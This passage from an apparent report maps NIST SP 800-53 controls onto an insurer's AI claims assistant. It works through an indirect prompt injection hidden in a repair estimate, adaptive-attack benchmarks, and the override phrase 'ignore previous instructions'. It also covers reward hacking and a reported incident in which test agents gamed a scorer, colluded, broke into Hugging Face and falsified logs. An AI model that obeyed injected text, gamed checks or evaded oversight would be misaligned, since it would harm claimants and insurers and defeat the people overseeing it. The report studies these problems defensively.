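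A filter on the assistant's answers can block policy numbers and other details with a fixed format. It is less reliable with a sentence about a hip operation, which might be a leak or part of the claim under discussion. The surest protection is to leave the medical reports out of fine-tuning. The insurer would then have to accept a model trained on less information about injury claims, or replace the reports with short summaries that omit anything identifying. NIST's candidates for the overlay include a suitable enhancement, SI-12(2), which covers minimizing personal information in testing, training and research.

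### Limiting what one record can reveal

Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit when the insurer does need sensitive records. Let *A* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, *D* the insurer's training data, and *D′* the same data without one claim. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of models that it might produce,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

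and the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. Whatever an attacker observes is then at most e^ε times as likely with the claim in the data as without it. By Bayes' rule, his odds that the claim was included can rise by no more than that factor.

The table shows how certain he could become that a claim was in the data if he initially puts the chance at 10 percent.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible belief after the attack |
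|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 percent |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23 percent |
| 3 | 20 | 69 percent |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7 percent |

These are upper limits, and a real attack may achieve much less. But at ε = 8 the guarantee rules out almost nothing. If an insurer reports that it uses differential privacy but doesn't give ε, an assessor learns very little.

She also needs to know what counts as one record. If a claimant has five claims in the data and the insurer protects each at ε = 1, the limit for all five together is ε = 5. The attacker's belief could then rise from 10 to 94 percent. The insurer would do better to treat all of a person's claims as one record.

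Developers usually apply the technique during training. At each step, they limit how much any one record can change the weights, then add random noise to hide its remaining effect. The methods for large models generally guarantee a slightly weaker version of the formula, with a very small constant added to the right-hand side. The noise reduces accuracy, probably most on rare kinds of claim, where the model has few examples to learn from.

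Because the noise is in the weights, the privacy limit holds no matter how many questions an attacker asks or how many accounts he uses, which is a large advantage over a query limit. The insurer would lose this advantage if it added noise to each answer instead, since an attacker could combine many answers and the values of ε would add up.

SI-19(6), the catalog's entry on differential privacy, is outside the moderate baseline but on NIST's list of candidates for the overlay. Supporters of tailoring can cite it as an existing control with a provable effect on this risk. However, it protects individual training records, but not facts about large groups, the model's general abilities or the medical report that the assistant is reading. It also doesn't defend against the altered photograph.

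### The controls on queries and outputs

Several other controls in the catalog seem relevant to permitted queries. The table separates those the insurer already has under the moderate baseline from those it would have to add.

| Control | In the moderate baseline | What it can contribute | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-10, input validation | Yes | Rejects files with the wrong format or size | An altered photograph in a valid file |
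| SI-4 and SI-4(2), system monitoring | Yes | Finds repeated queries and linked accounts | Attacks that need few queries or blend into normal traffic |
| AC-23, data mining protection | No | Limits queries and the detail in responses | Queries spread over many accounts |
| SC-5(3), denial-of-service monitoring | No | Detects unusual demand on the system | Slow, steady copying |
| SC-7(10), prevention of exfiltration | No | Requires regular tests for leaks | Leaks that the tests didn't trigger |
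| SI-19(6), differential privacy | No | Limits what the model reveals about one record | Evasion, model copying and facts about groups |

AC-23 is the control that comes closest to addressing this problem. Its discussion, reprinted in CSF Tools' *AC-23*, recommends limiting the number and frequency of database queries, restricting the types of response, applying differential privacy and alerting staff to atypical queries. These measures all make sense for a model, but the discussion concerns information in an organization's data stores, and a person who questions the assistant never queries the claims database. An overlay could fix this with one sentence extending the control to models trained on the data. Even then, people could use multiple accounts to get around the query limits.

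People who have studied the question disagree on where AC-23 belongs. Kressel and colleagues list it for the disclosure of sensitive information but not for model exposure, which covers copying models. The controls they list for model exposure mostly protect files and systems, and none sets a query limit. NIST's outline doesn't include AC-23 among its examples or candidates, although NIST says the list is incomplete. In the interview guide by Kressel and colleagues, the expected answer on AC-23 is that the organization protects the platform by "[methods]". An insurer could fill in that blank with a daily query limit too high to hinder a serious attacker.

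The match between SC-5(3) and model copying is weaker. myctrl.tools' *SC-5(3) Detection And Monitoring* reprints a requirement to look for signs of denial-of-service attacks and to check that the system has enough resources. NIST's outline lists only one attack identifier beside this control, the one for model extraction. Yet an attacker who spreads 10,000 queries over a month sends one about every four minutes, which hardly affects the server. The control is more useful against someone who uploads documents that require unusual amounts of computation, because monitoring can detect the demand on the system. Kressel and colleagues expect some extra cost to remain even with denial-of-service protection.

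The prevention and testing parts of SC-7(10) differ in value here. The prevention methods suggested in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration* include checking protocol formats and looking for unexpected volumes or types of traffic. When the assistant repeats a medical detail in a reply, the format is correct and the traffic is normal, so these checks would not detect the leak.

The testing requirement is more promising. The insurer could add 50 invented claimants to its fine-tuning data, each with an invented injury, and have testers try to extract those injuries from the finished model. If they recover five, the insurer has measured a leak and can remove data or train with more noise. Even if they recover none, a better-informed attacker might still extract a real claimant's injury. NIST's text for SC-7(10) lists the identifiers for model extraction and several privacy attacks, but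 not the one for data extraction, in which a generative model repeats its training text. The outline covers predictive AI, so following it may not include this test.

System monitoring has the best chance of any control in the moderate baseline against large-scale copying. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-4* reprints a discussion that includes access patterns among the things to observe, and Anthropic's detection programs are an advanced form of such monitoring. But an organization can comply with the control by watching each account separately, which would miss most of what Anthropic describes. A version tailored to this threat should require comparisons across accounts.

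False alarms limit the usefulness of even a good detector. Suppose a service has a million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to a copying campaign. A detector that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will produce 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Only about 8 percent of the flagged accounts belong to the campaign, so the company can't close them all. It needs further evidence, such as a shared payment card, but an attacker can avoid that link by paying for separate cards.

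An assessor can test part of this by opening 20 accounts with the same card, sending variations of one prompt from all of them and seeing whether anyone notices. She could then repeat the test with 20 different cards and slower, more varied prompts. Comparing the results would show how much the company's monitoring depends on attackers being careless.

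## Prompt injection and the misuse of an agent's permissions

A language model may follow instructions in a document it was only supposed to read. An altered document can therefore change what the whole assistant does next, whereas an altered photograph changes one judgment by the image model. Because the claims assistant has a payment tool, whoever wrote the instructions may be able to spend the insurer's money.

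### One repair estimate, from upload to payment

A driver uploads an estimate for a $400 bumper repair. He has added an instruction on the last page to pay $1,900 immediately, in text too pale for a person to notice. The upload server checks the file's type and size and accepts it. A program extracts the text and joins it to the insurer's instructions and the driver's policy, so the model receives all three as one sequence of tokens. The model responds with a request to the payment tool for $1,900. The tool confirms that the request comes from the assistant's account and is under the $2,000 limit, and sends the money.

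Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives inside a document rather than from the assistant's user. The driver didn't steal a password, and every control on the payment worked as the insurer had configured it. Access enforcement (AC-3) allowed a payment that the assistant had permission to make. The log shows the right account, an ordinary amount and an open claim.

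An employee who reads the assistant's summary of the claim may not notice anything either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested whether attacks could be concealed in this way. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and kept any sign of it out of its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The insurer should therefore check the payment records instead of trusting the assistant's description of what it did.

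### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

SQL injection, which attackers have used for nearly 30 years, looks like the same problem as prompt injection. Suppose the insurer's employees can search for claims by surname. The search program builds a database command by placing the typed surname between two quotation marks. If someone types a quotation mark, it ends the surname early, and the database treats whatever follows as part of the command. He might get every claim in the database instead of one.

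Input validation (SI-10) stops this in a field that accepts only digits, such as a claim number. It is harder to apply to surnames, because a legitimate name like O'Brien contains the apostrophe that causes the problem. The lasting solution is a parameterized query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and supplies the surname only after the database has worked out the command's structure. The database then compares the surname with other surnames and never runs it as a command, whatever it contains. SP 800-53 describes this technique under SI-10(6), an enhancement that covers preventing injections of untrusted data and is not in any of the three baselines.

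Read literally, SI-10(6) also covers the repair estimate, but the insurer has no reliable way to comply. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. A database handles commands and data differently, so developers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and it processes the driver's tokens in the same way as the insurer's.

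The insurer can put the estimate between markers and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. But that instruction is only more text, and the model may still follow the driver's order. A filter for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is weaker, because an attacker can reword an order in more ways than the filter can list.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces the difference to the formal grammar that SQL has and ordinary language lacks. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused deputy attack, someone without privileges gets a privileged program to make a request for him, as the driver did. David C advises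 organizations to reduce the likelihood and impact of such attacks, and to reconsider using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. His argument is about current models and doesn't rule out a future design with a real boundary.

Kressel and colleagues put prompt attacks under insecure deserialization, the weakness behind malicious pickle files. The comparison is reasonable, but the insurer can't refuse letters the way it can refuse pickle files. The entry lists input validation (SI-10) for the platform, the model and the data, plus denial-of-service protection (SC-5) for the platform. They call for rigorous sanitizing and validation, but concede that attackers may still exploit unknown flaws in a neural network.

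The entry on deserialization doesn't include controls on permissions. Those are in the entry on unauthorized access to the platform, which also mentions injected instructions and lists AC-3 and least privilege (AC-6). An insurer that looked up only deserialization would therefore concentrate on checking inputs, which the evidence suggests is the weaker approach.

### How defenses performed against attackers who adapt

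Many defenses try to get the model, or a separate filter, to recognize an attack. Their designers usually tested them on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, tested twelve defenses against attackers who could observe each result and try again. The researchers used three kinds of automated attack and a competition with more than 500 participants, and deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. Most of the defenses had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

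Two of the twelve mainly target jailbreaks. The table shows results for some of the others.

| Approach | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching) | Marks the trusted text or repeats the user's request | Above 95 percent |
| Training (MetaSecAlign) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96 percent |
| Detection (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor) | Has another model screen the text | Above 90 percent |
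| Detection (PIGuard) | Has another model screen the text | 71 percent |
| Hidden check (MELON) | Runs the model again on a different task and compares its tool calls | 76 percent, or 95 percent if the attacker knows the method |

MetaSecAlign let through only 2 percent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. An assessor who reran those attacks would have approved a defense that fails almost every time against a persistent attacker.

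Documents like the insurer's are especially hard for detectors. Many successful attacks contained nothing obviously hostile, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block harmless text, such as "Please pay the attached invoice promptly" in a claim letter. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. The attack success rates they report also don't predict how often a random attacker would succeed. In the tests of detectors, for example, the automated attacker had access to the detector's confidence score, which the driver would not have.

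Some newer models resist much better. In a competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that call tools, the type closest to the claims assistant, were more vulnerable than those that write code or operate a computer screen. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. A claimant would usually have neither advantage, so the researchers treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that must succeed in a single turn.

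*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than 1 percent of attacks carried over from that competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To test whether the low success rate meant the problem was solved, the Google DeepMind researchers built 100 scenarios in which the attacker had to make an agent call a tool unrelated to its task. An automated attacker running on Gemini 4 Argon could try each scenario up to 320 times.

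| Model under attack | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts | Scenarios broken within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99 | 99 |

The last three are open-weight models, like the one the insurer downloaded. Their poor results matter more to the insurer than Argon's much better ones, unless it is willing to rent a model instead.

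The test was harsh in some respects. The researchers turned off the defenses Google runs outside its Gemini models. The unrelated actions were not necessarily harmful, so the models had less reason to refuse. In a smaller test with those defenses on, a different attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with at most 25 queries per scenario.

The choice of attacking model also made a large difference. When older Gemini Flash models attacked Argon, it withstood all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. A good result can become outdated when attackers get a better model, even if the insurer changes nothing. As in tests for evasion, an assessor should record the attacker, the number of attempts and the date.

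### Why a low failure rate may not be enough

If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1 percent per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 63 percent. Even at 0.5 percent, the figure is 39 percent.

Real attempts are not fully independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed at least once 99 percent of the time. The observed 63.0 percent suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

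The formula can also underestimate an attacker who learns. Argon lost 13 scenarios in the first 150 attempts. At that pace it would have lost about 26 after 320 attempts, but it lost 34. In both experiments, a hundred attempts were still far more dangerous than one.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a single success can do. If 300 claimants each try once to obtain $2,000 and 1 percent succeed, the insurer loses about $6,000 instead of $600,000, which it might accept. But if one success could send every claimant's medical reports to a stranger, stopping 99 percent of attempts would give the claimants little protection.

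David C recommends logging tool calls and looking for failures, which can reveal an attacker because he will probably need to refine his method. A driver who submits a hundred strange estimates under one policy should attract attention. However, as with a public image model, he can practice on a downloaded copy of the assistant's open-weight model without the insurer seeing. The insurer's fine-tuning makes its copy somewhat different, but attacks often work on several models. In Dziemian and colleagues' benchmark, the 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models.

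### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

Supporters of tailoring can accept all these results and still argue that existing controls are sufficient. Their best argument assumes that a stranger may take control of the model. The insurer then protects its payment system from the assistant as it would from any other untrusted program, and the catalog has many controls for this. Access enforcement, least privilege, information flow enforcement (AC-4) and process isolation (SC-39) are all in the moderate baseline.

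Narisetty and colleagues show that recent defenses of this kind reuse ideas from the 1970s. One of these ideas is the reference monitor, a component that checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough for people to verify. Control AC-25 in SP 800-53 has nearly the same description, but none of the baselines include it.

David C suggests that designers consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The driver may submit a claim but not approve one, so an assistant that has read his estimate couldn't approve it either. This rule would stop the attack, but it would also end automatic payments, since the insurer can't settle a claim without reading it.

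If the insurer wants to keep automatic payments, it can instead limit what each hidden order could achieve.

| Hidden order | Limit outside the model | Control | Loss still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a stranger's bank account | Pay only the account in the policy record | AC-3 | None, unless the attacker can also change the record |
| Pay the driver $1,900 for a $400 repair | Cap each payment using a list of repair prices | AC-3 | An overpayment up to the cap |
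| Quote another claimant's medical report | Open only the files of the current claim | AC-6 | Details from the current claim |
| Email the claim file to an outsider | Send each document only to people entitled to it | AC-4 | A leak to someone wrongly listed as entitled |

The driver's own order is the hardest to block completely, because he is the rightful payee and his documents are supposed to influence the payment. A price list helps because he didn't write it. An employee's approval also helps, provided she reads the estimate and not just the assistant's summary.

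These limits are also much easier to assess than the model's resistance to injection. The assessor can replace the model with a short script that uses the assistant's account to request the worst payments she can think of, such as $1,999 to a stranger or the same claim twice, so she doesn't have to find an injection that works. If the payment system refuses them all, it will also refuse them when an injection causes the model to request them.

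A fixed check can work well when its task is simple. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations against an automated attacker that tried to make models reveal secrets the researchers had embedded. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can search for an exact secret, but not for every possible description of a claimant's injury.

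Isolation matters more for agents that run code. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, urged NIST to favor virtual machines over containers. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so an agent that exploits a flaw there might reach the other containers. The claims assistant doesn't run code, and a short list of permitted tools gives it most of the same protection.

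### What one such design costs

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies information flow control to an entire agent. It uses two models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. At the insurer, it could handle a claim as follows:

1. An employee asks the system to settle claim 4417.
2. A planning model, which sees her request but not the driver's documents, writes a short program. The program reads the estimate, extracts the total, looks up the policyholder's bank account and pays the total if it is under $2,000.
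3. The interpreter runs the program. To extract the total, it calls a second model, which reads the estimate but has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source. It knows, for example, that the total came from the driver and the account number from the policy record.
5. Before paying, it checks the labels against the insurer's rules, one of which is that account numbers must come from policy records.

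The hidden instruction reaches only the second model. It might make that model report $1,900 instead of $400, but it can't add a step to the program or redirect the money. The insurer would still need its price list to catch the false total.

The labels also allow finer control than banning certain tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent with permission to send email. A sandbox that allows email can't stop an injected instruction from mailing out sensitive data, but CaMeL can block the email based on where the data came from.

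According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, and none of the injections it aims to prevent succeeded. An undefended agent completed 84 percent. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes it more expensive to run. An insurer could probably accept the lower completion rate and higher cost for payments, especially if employees handle the claims that CaMeL can't.

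One difficulty is that the planning model has to write its program before seeing any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, found that tool descriptions had to state the format of their results in advance for the agents to be reasonably useful. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job. Specifying the format would be easy for the insurer's policy database, but a claim letter might unexpectedly mention a second car, and the plan may have no step for handling it.

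The rules can be a weak point too. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticizes CaMeL's policies as "temporally local", which makes them poorly suited to rules about a sequence of actions. The freeze after $20,000 of automatic payments is such a rule, so the insurer should enforce it in the payment system, which keeps a running total. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), another design stopped every adaptive attack on AgentDojo, but the researchers supplied it with ideal rules for each task, so the result shows how well the system enforces good rules but not whether a busy insurer would write good ones.

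Labels also depend on people using the system correctly. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these designs generally trust whatever the user types. If the employee pastes a paragraph from the driver's letter into her request, the system will trust his words as if she had written them.

Some designs are easier to apply to agents already in use. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a set of rules that checks an agent's tool calls from outside the agent. The rules reduced the success rate of injections from 18.0 to 5.3 percent and wrongly blocked 0.8 percent of useful tasks. But these results come from applying the rules to recordings of earlier runs, so the attackers had no chance to adapt.

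Narisetty and colleagues warned in June 2026 that researchers had mostly tested outside enforcement on fixed lists of attacks, the method that had made the earlier defenses look strong. They then ran an adaptive test of Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack written specifically to get around it succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. The test used one small model and one hand-written attack. They say the result is consistent with outside enforcement being harder to beat but doesn't establish it.

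Outside enforcement is still likely to hold up better than a filter for hostile text, because persuasive wording may change what the model requests but can't affect a program that compares two account numbers. An attacker would have to find a permitted action that serves his purpose, a mistake in the rules or a flaw in the program. Security engineers have long experience with all three, which supports the case for building on existing controls. But the moderate baseline doesn't require an insurer to build anything like CaMeL. An insurer could also satisfy AC-4 with a firewall between two networks, which would let the driver's order through.

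### Whose authority the agent is using

A payment system can apply such limits only if it can identify the program making a request and check what that program may do. The moderate baseline provides much of what this requires. Account management (AC-2) covers the assistant's account, and authenticator management (IA-5) covers its passwords and keys. User identification (IA-2) requires the organization to link processes to the users they act for. IA-9, which requires services and applications to prove their identity before they communicate, is well suited to the link between the assistant and the payment tool, but none of the baselines include it.

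These controls can establish that the assistant requested a payment for an employee, but not whose instruction it followed. The employee started the task, the insurer wrote the standing instructions and the driver wrote the estimate, but the log records only the assistant and perhaps the employee. The insurer should therefore consider logging the model's full input and output along with its tool use, as David C suggests. An investigator could then find the driver's instruction, though only after the payment.

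Many of the companies that answered NIST's request for information want agents to have more than an ordinary service account. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation were among those asking for agents to have their own identities. This group mainly asked for unique credentials that others can verify, narrowly defined permissions, and revocation at machine speed.

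Narrow permissions would help the insurer most. The assistant's account can pay up to $2,000 on any open claim. The insurer could instead issue a credential for each task, such as one that expires after ten minutes and allows a single payment on claim 4417 to the policyholder's account. Instructions hidden in that claim could then not trigger payments on other claims. AC-6 already calls for this degree of restriction in principle, but an organization can also comply with one permanent account that has a list of permitted tools.

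Permissions are harder to limit when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the assistant asks a repair network's agent to confirm a price, and that agent asks a parts supplier's agent. If the assistant's own credential is passed down this chain, the supplier's agent can make payments too. Each agent should receive only the permissions it needs, in a form the next company can check. Cloudflare's comments to NIST mention cryptographic proof of permissions, which could make this possible. The insurer can't set this up alone, because the other companies have to accept the same kind of proof.

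Revocation has to be fast because an agent can act quickly. At one payment a second, an assistant could make 300 payments in five minutes. AC-2(13), an enhancement in the moderate baseline, requires an organization to set a time limit for disabling the accounts of individuals who pose a significant risk. An hour might be reasonable for a disloyal employee, but it is far too long for this assistant. An overlay could extend the enhancement to agents and set a limit in seconds. The insurer would need an automatic switch to meet that limit.

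Some of these companies are promoting their own designs. GoDaddy, for example, proposed a naming service for agents based on internet domain names. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST chooses would become the default that other firms have to build on, and could keep competitors out of the market.

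## Harm from authorized users and from agents acting on their own

Narrow permissions and fast revocation help the insurer when an outsider tries to use the assistant's authority. They help less when an employee misuses the assistant, or when the assistant does something harmful that nobody asked for. Both can happen without an intruder, so it isn't obvious that a security baseline should cover them.

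### An employee who misuses the assistant

Suppose a claims handler has the assistant write repair estimates for damage that never happened, then sends them to other insurers where he holds policies. The model's developer trained it to refuse requests for forged documents, but the handler jailbreaks it by finding a wording that works. He has used his own account, opened no file without permission and changed no records. The confidentiality, integrity and availability of his employer's systems and data are intact, but the other insurers lose money.

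This harm doesn't affect the system's rating under FIPS 199, which considers only confidentiality, integrity and availability. The rating would be the same even if the handler had obtained instructions for making a poison. Measuring coverage by expected harm doesn't help either if the insurer counts only its own losses, because the average loss is then close to zero.

The catalog's controls can still apply to the handler through the insurer's own rules. PL-4, which is in all three baselines, requires users to acknowledge rules of behavior before they get access. If those rules limit the assistant to claims work, writing forged estimates is unauthorized use, and system monitoring (SI-4) requires the insurer to identify it. An assessor can confirm in a few minutes that employees signed the rules, but a dishonest employee will sign them too. Monitoring is more useful if the insurer keeps the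 text of each request. Even so, a reviewer could easily overlook two forged estimates a month among thousands of genuine drafts.

Information output filtering (SI-15) comes closer to stopping the harm, though none of the baselines include it. It requires an organization to check that a program's output is consistent with the expected content. The claims assistant has one job, so the insurer can describe the expected content fairly well. The insurer could withhold any document that isn't a decision or a letter about an open claim, and an assessor could test the filter by asking the assistant for a repair estimate.

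A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to filter this way. Its users expect poems, computer code and chemistry homework, so its owner has no short description of valid output. Input validation has the same difficulty with letters.

### Safeguards that developers add

Companies that sell access to general-purpose models therefore try to judge what a request is for. OpenAI describes several such safeguards in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Its customer products include systems that detect potentially dangerous cybersecurity tasks and block them before they reach the model. The model also has standing instructions to stay within bounds. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review actions that need elevated permissions before they run. Access enforcement (AC-3) would allow a request from any customer with the right account, but these safeguards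 can refuse it because of its content.

OpenAI says the blocking systems would have flagged the high-risk answers its models gave in the cybersecurity test that led to the incident. The tasks in that test were openly about exploiting software, so this is weak evidence that the systems would catch a user who disguises what he wants.

Tests with determined attackers are more informative. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that two groups, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told NIST of adaptive attacks that beat defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks more than 90 percent of the time. The groups whose filings they summarize reject "the model will refuse" as a control. The 90 percent figure matches the results of Nasr and colleagues, so it probably isn't independent evidence. A company that combines filters with account bans and human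 investigators might do better than the individual defenses Nasr and colleagues tested, but their results don't show by how much.

The insurer gets little of this protection because it downloaded its model. A developer's filters run on the developer's servers, so the only protection that comes with the download is the refusals trained into the weights. Anyone who has the weights can try to remove those refusals by further training. The insurer would have to build its own filter, which it would naturally record under SI-15.

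### An agent that misbehaves without an attacker

Now suppose every employee and claimant is honest. The insurer wants faster service, so it compares new versions of the assistant by the share of claims each closes within two days. Some claims lack a photograph or a receipt, and paying them closes them sooner than asking for the missing document. The version that pays small incomplete claims scores best, so the insurer deploys it.

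Each payment comes from the right account, goes to the rightful policyholder and stays under the $2,000 limit. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, meaning that a model achieves a measured goal in a way its designers didn't intend. The insurer's selection process favors this behavior, unlike an ordinary mistake such as misreading an exclusion. If the insurer adds a check but keeps selecting by the same score, it may end up choosing a version that gets around the check.

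The limits that contain an injected instruction also contain an agent acting on its own. A payment cap, for example, applies whatever the reason for the payment. But a search for hostile text would not detect this behavior, because no such text caused it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organization that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The agents came from several major developers. The count alone doesn't show how often such incidents occur, because it doesn't include the tasks agents completed without trouble.

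### What happened at Hugging Face

In the best-documented case, agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. It had intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

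Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since no model has solved 198 of them in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board they had created on a shared internal service.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), co-written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reconstructs what the agents did. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

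Nobody had asked for the attack, and agents recognized in their recorded reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90 percent quickly took part.

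OpenAI's report describes several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7, but the agents were communicating again the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

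Most of these failures involve controls in the moderate baseline. The boundary around the test environment (SC-7) depended on a shared service that agents could exploit. Many workloads shared a credential, which made it harder to limit any one of them or trace its actions. Monitoring (SI-4) worked on June 27, but incident handling (IR-4) didn't contain the problem. OpenAI concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain as important as ever, but that no single control should be relied on alone.

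Apart from the unreported vulnerabilities that the agents exploited, the main cause that these controls could not address was what the models had learned in training. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of infrastructure outside the task both increased over the training runs behind the main model, and that training had rewarded some of this behavior. Better isolation could have stopped the agents from getting out, but they would still have been inclined to try.

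OpenAI has some evidence that other safeguards reduce that inclination. In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents were more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with a customer product's instructions and software. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made both claims with hindsight, when it already knew what to look for.

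METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so the only account of which safeguards failed comes from OpenAI. METR didn't take payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR also acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

### How far an agent resembles an employee

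Organizations already have controls for people who misuse legitimate access, and some would apply them to agents. Ericsson called agents "new insiders" in its comments to NIST, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary. The baselines contain several of these controls. The catalog also has PM-12, which requires an insider threat program, but it isn't in the low, moderate or high baseline because it belongs to a family of controls that apply to the whole organization. The other controls in this table are all in the moderate baseline.

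| Control | What makes it work with employees | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Two people seldom agree to commit the same fraud | Two copies of a model may make the same choice |
| PS-3, personnel screening | Past conduct is some guide to future conduct | Each round of fine-tuning can change how the model behaves |
| PL-4 and PS-8, rules and sanctions | People fear dismissal and prosecution | Instructions may help, but the threat of punishment has no clear equivalent |
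| AU-6, audit review | A reviewer often has time to act before the harm grows | An agent can act hundreds of times before anyone looks |
| PM-12, insider threat program | Managers and colleagues notice grievances or odd hours | Warning signs have to come from logs and permissions |

Separation of duties weakens the most when agents replace employees. If two employees each wrongly approve 2 percent of false claims, and their errors are independent, both will approve only 0.04 percent. If the insurer replaces them with two copies of one model that have the same error rate and make identical mistakes, both copies will approve 2 percent. Real copies would probably fall between these figures, since they may see different information. At Hugging Face, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The insurer should therefore have a person or a fixed rule check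 the assistant's payments, rather than another copy of the assistant.

Audit records need more protection than usual. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the recorded result of a command, all apparently in small tests. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. The moderate baseline already requires organizations to protect audit information from unauthorized changes (AU-9). For the claims assistant, this means the payment system should write the log somewhere the assistant can't reach.

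An insider program would also have to look for different warning signs. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, told NIST that organizations should treat it as a warning when an agent gradually accumulates credentials, stored information and organizational knowledge, even if no action has triggered an alert. The insurer could list everything the assistant can access on the day it starts work and check its access against that list every month. If it has gained access to the medical archive and nobody can explain why, an employee should remove that access and investigate.

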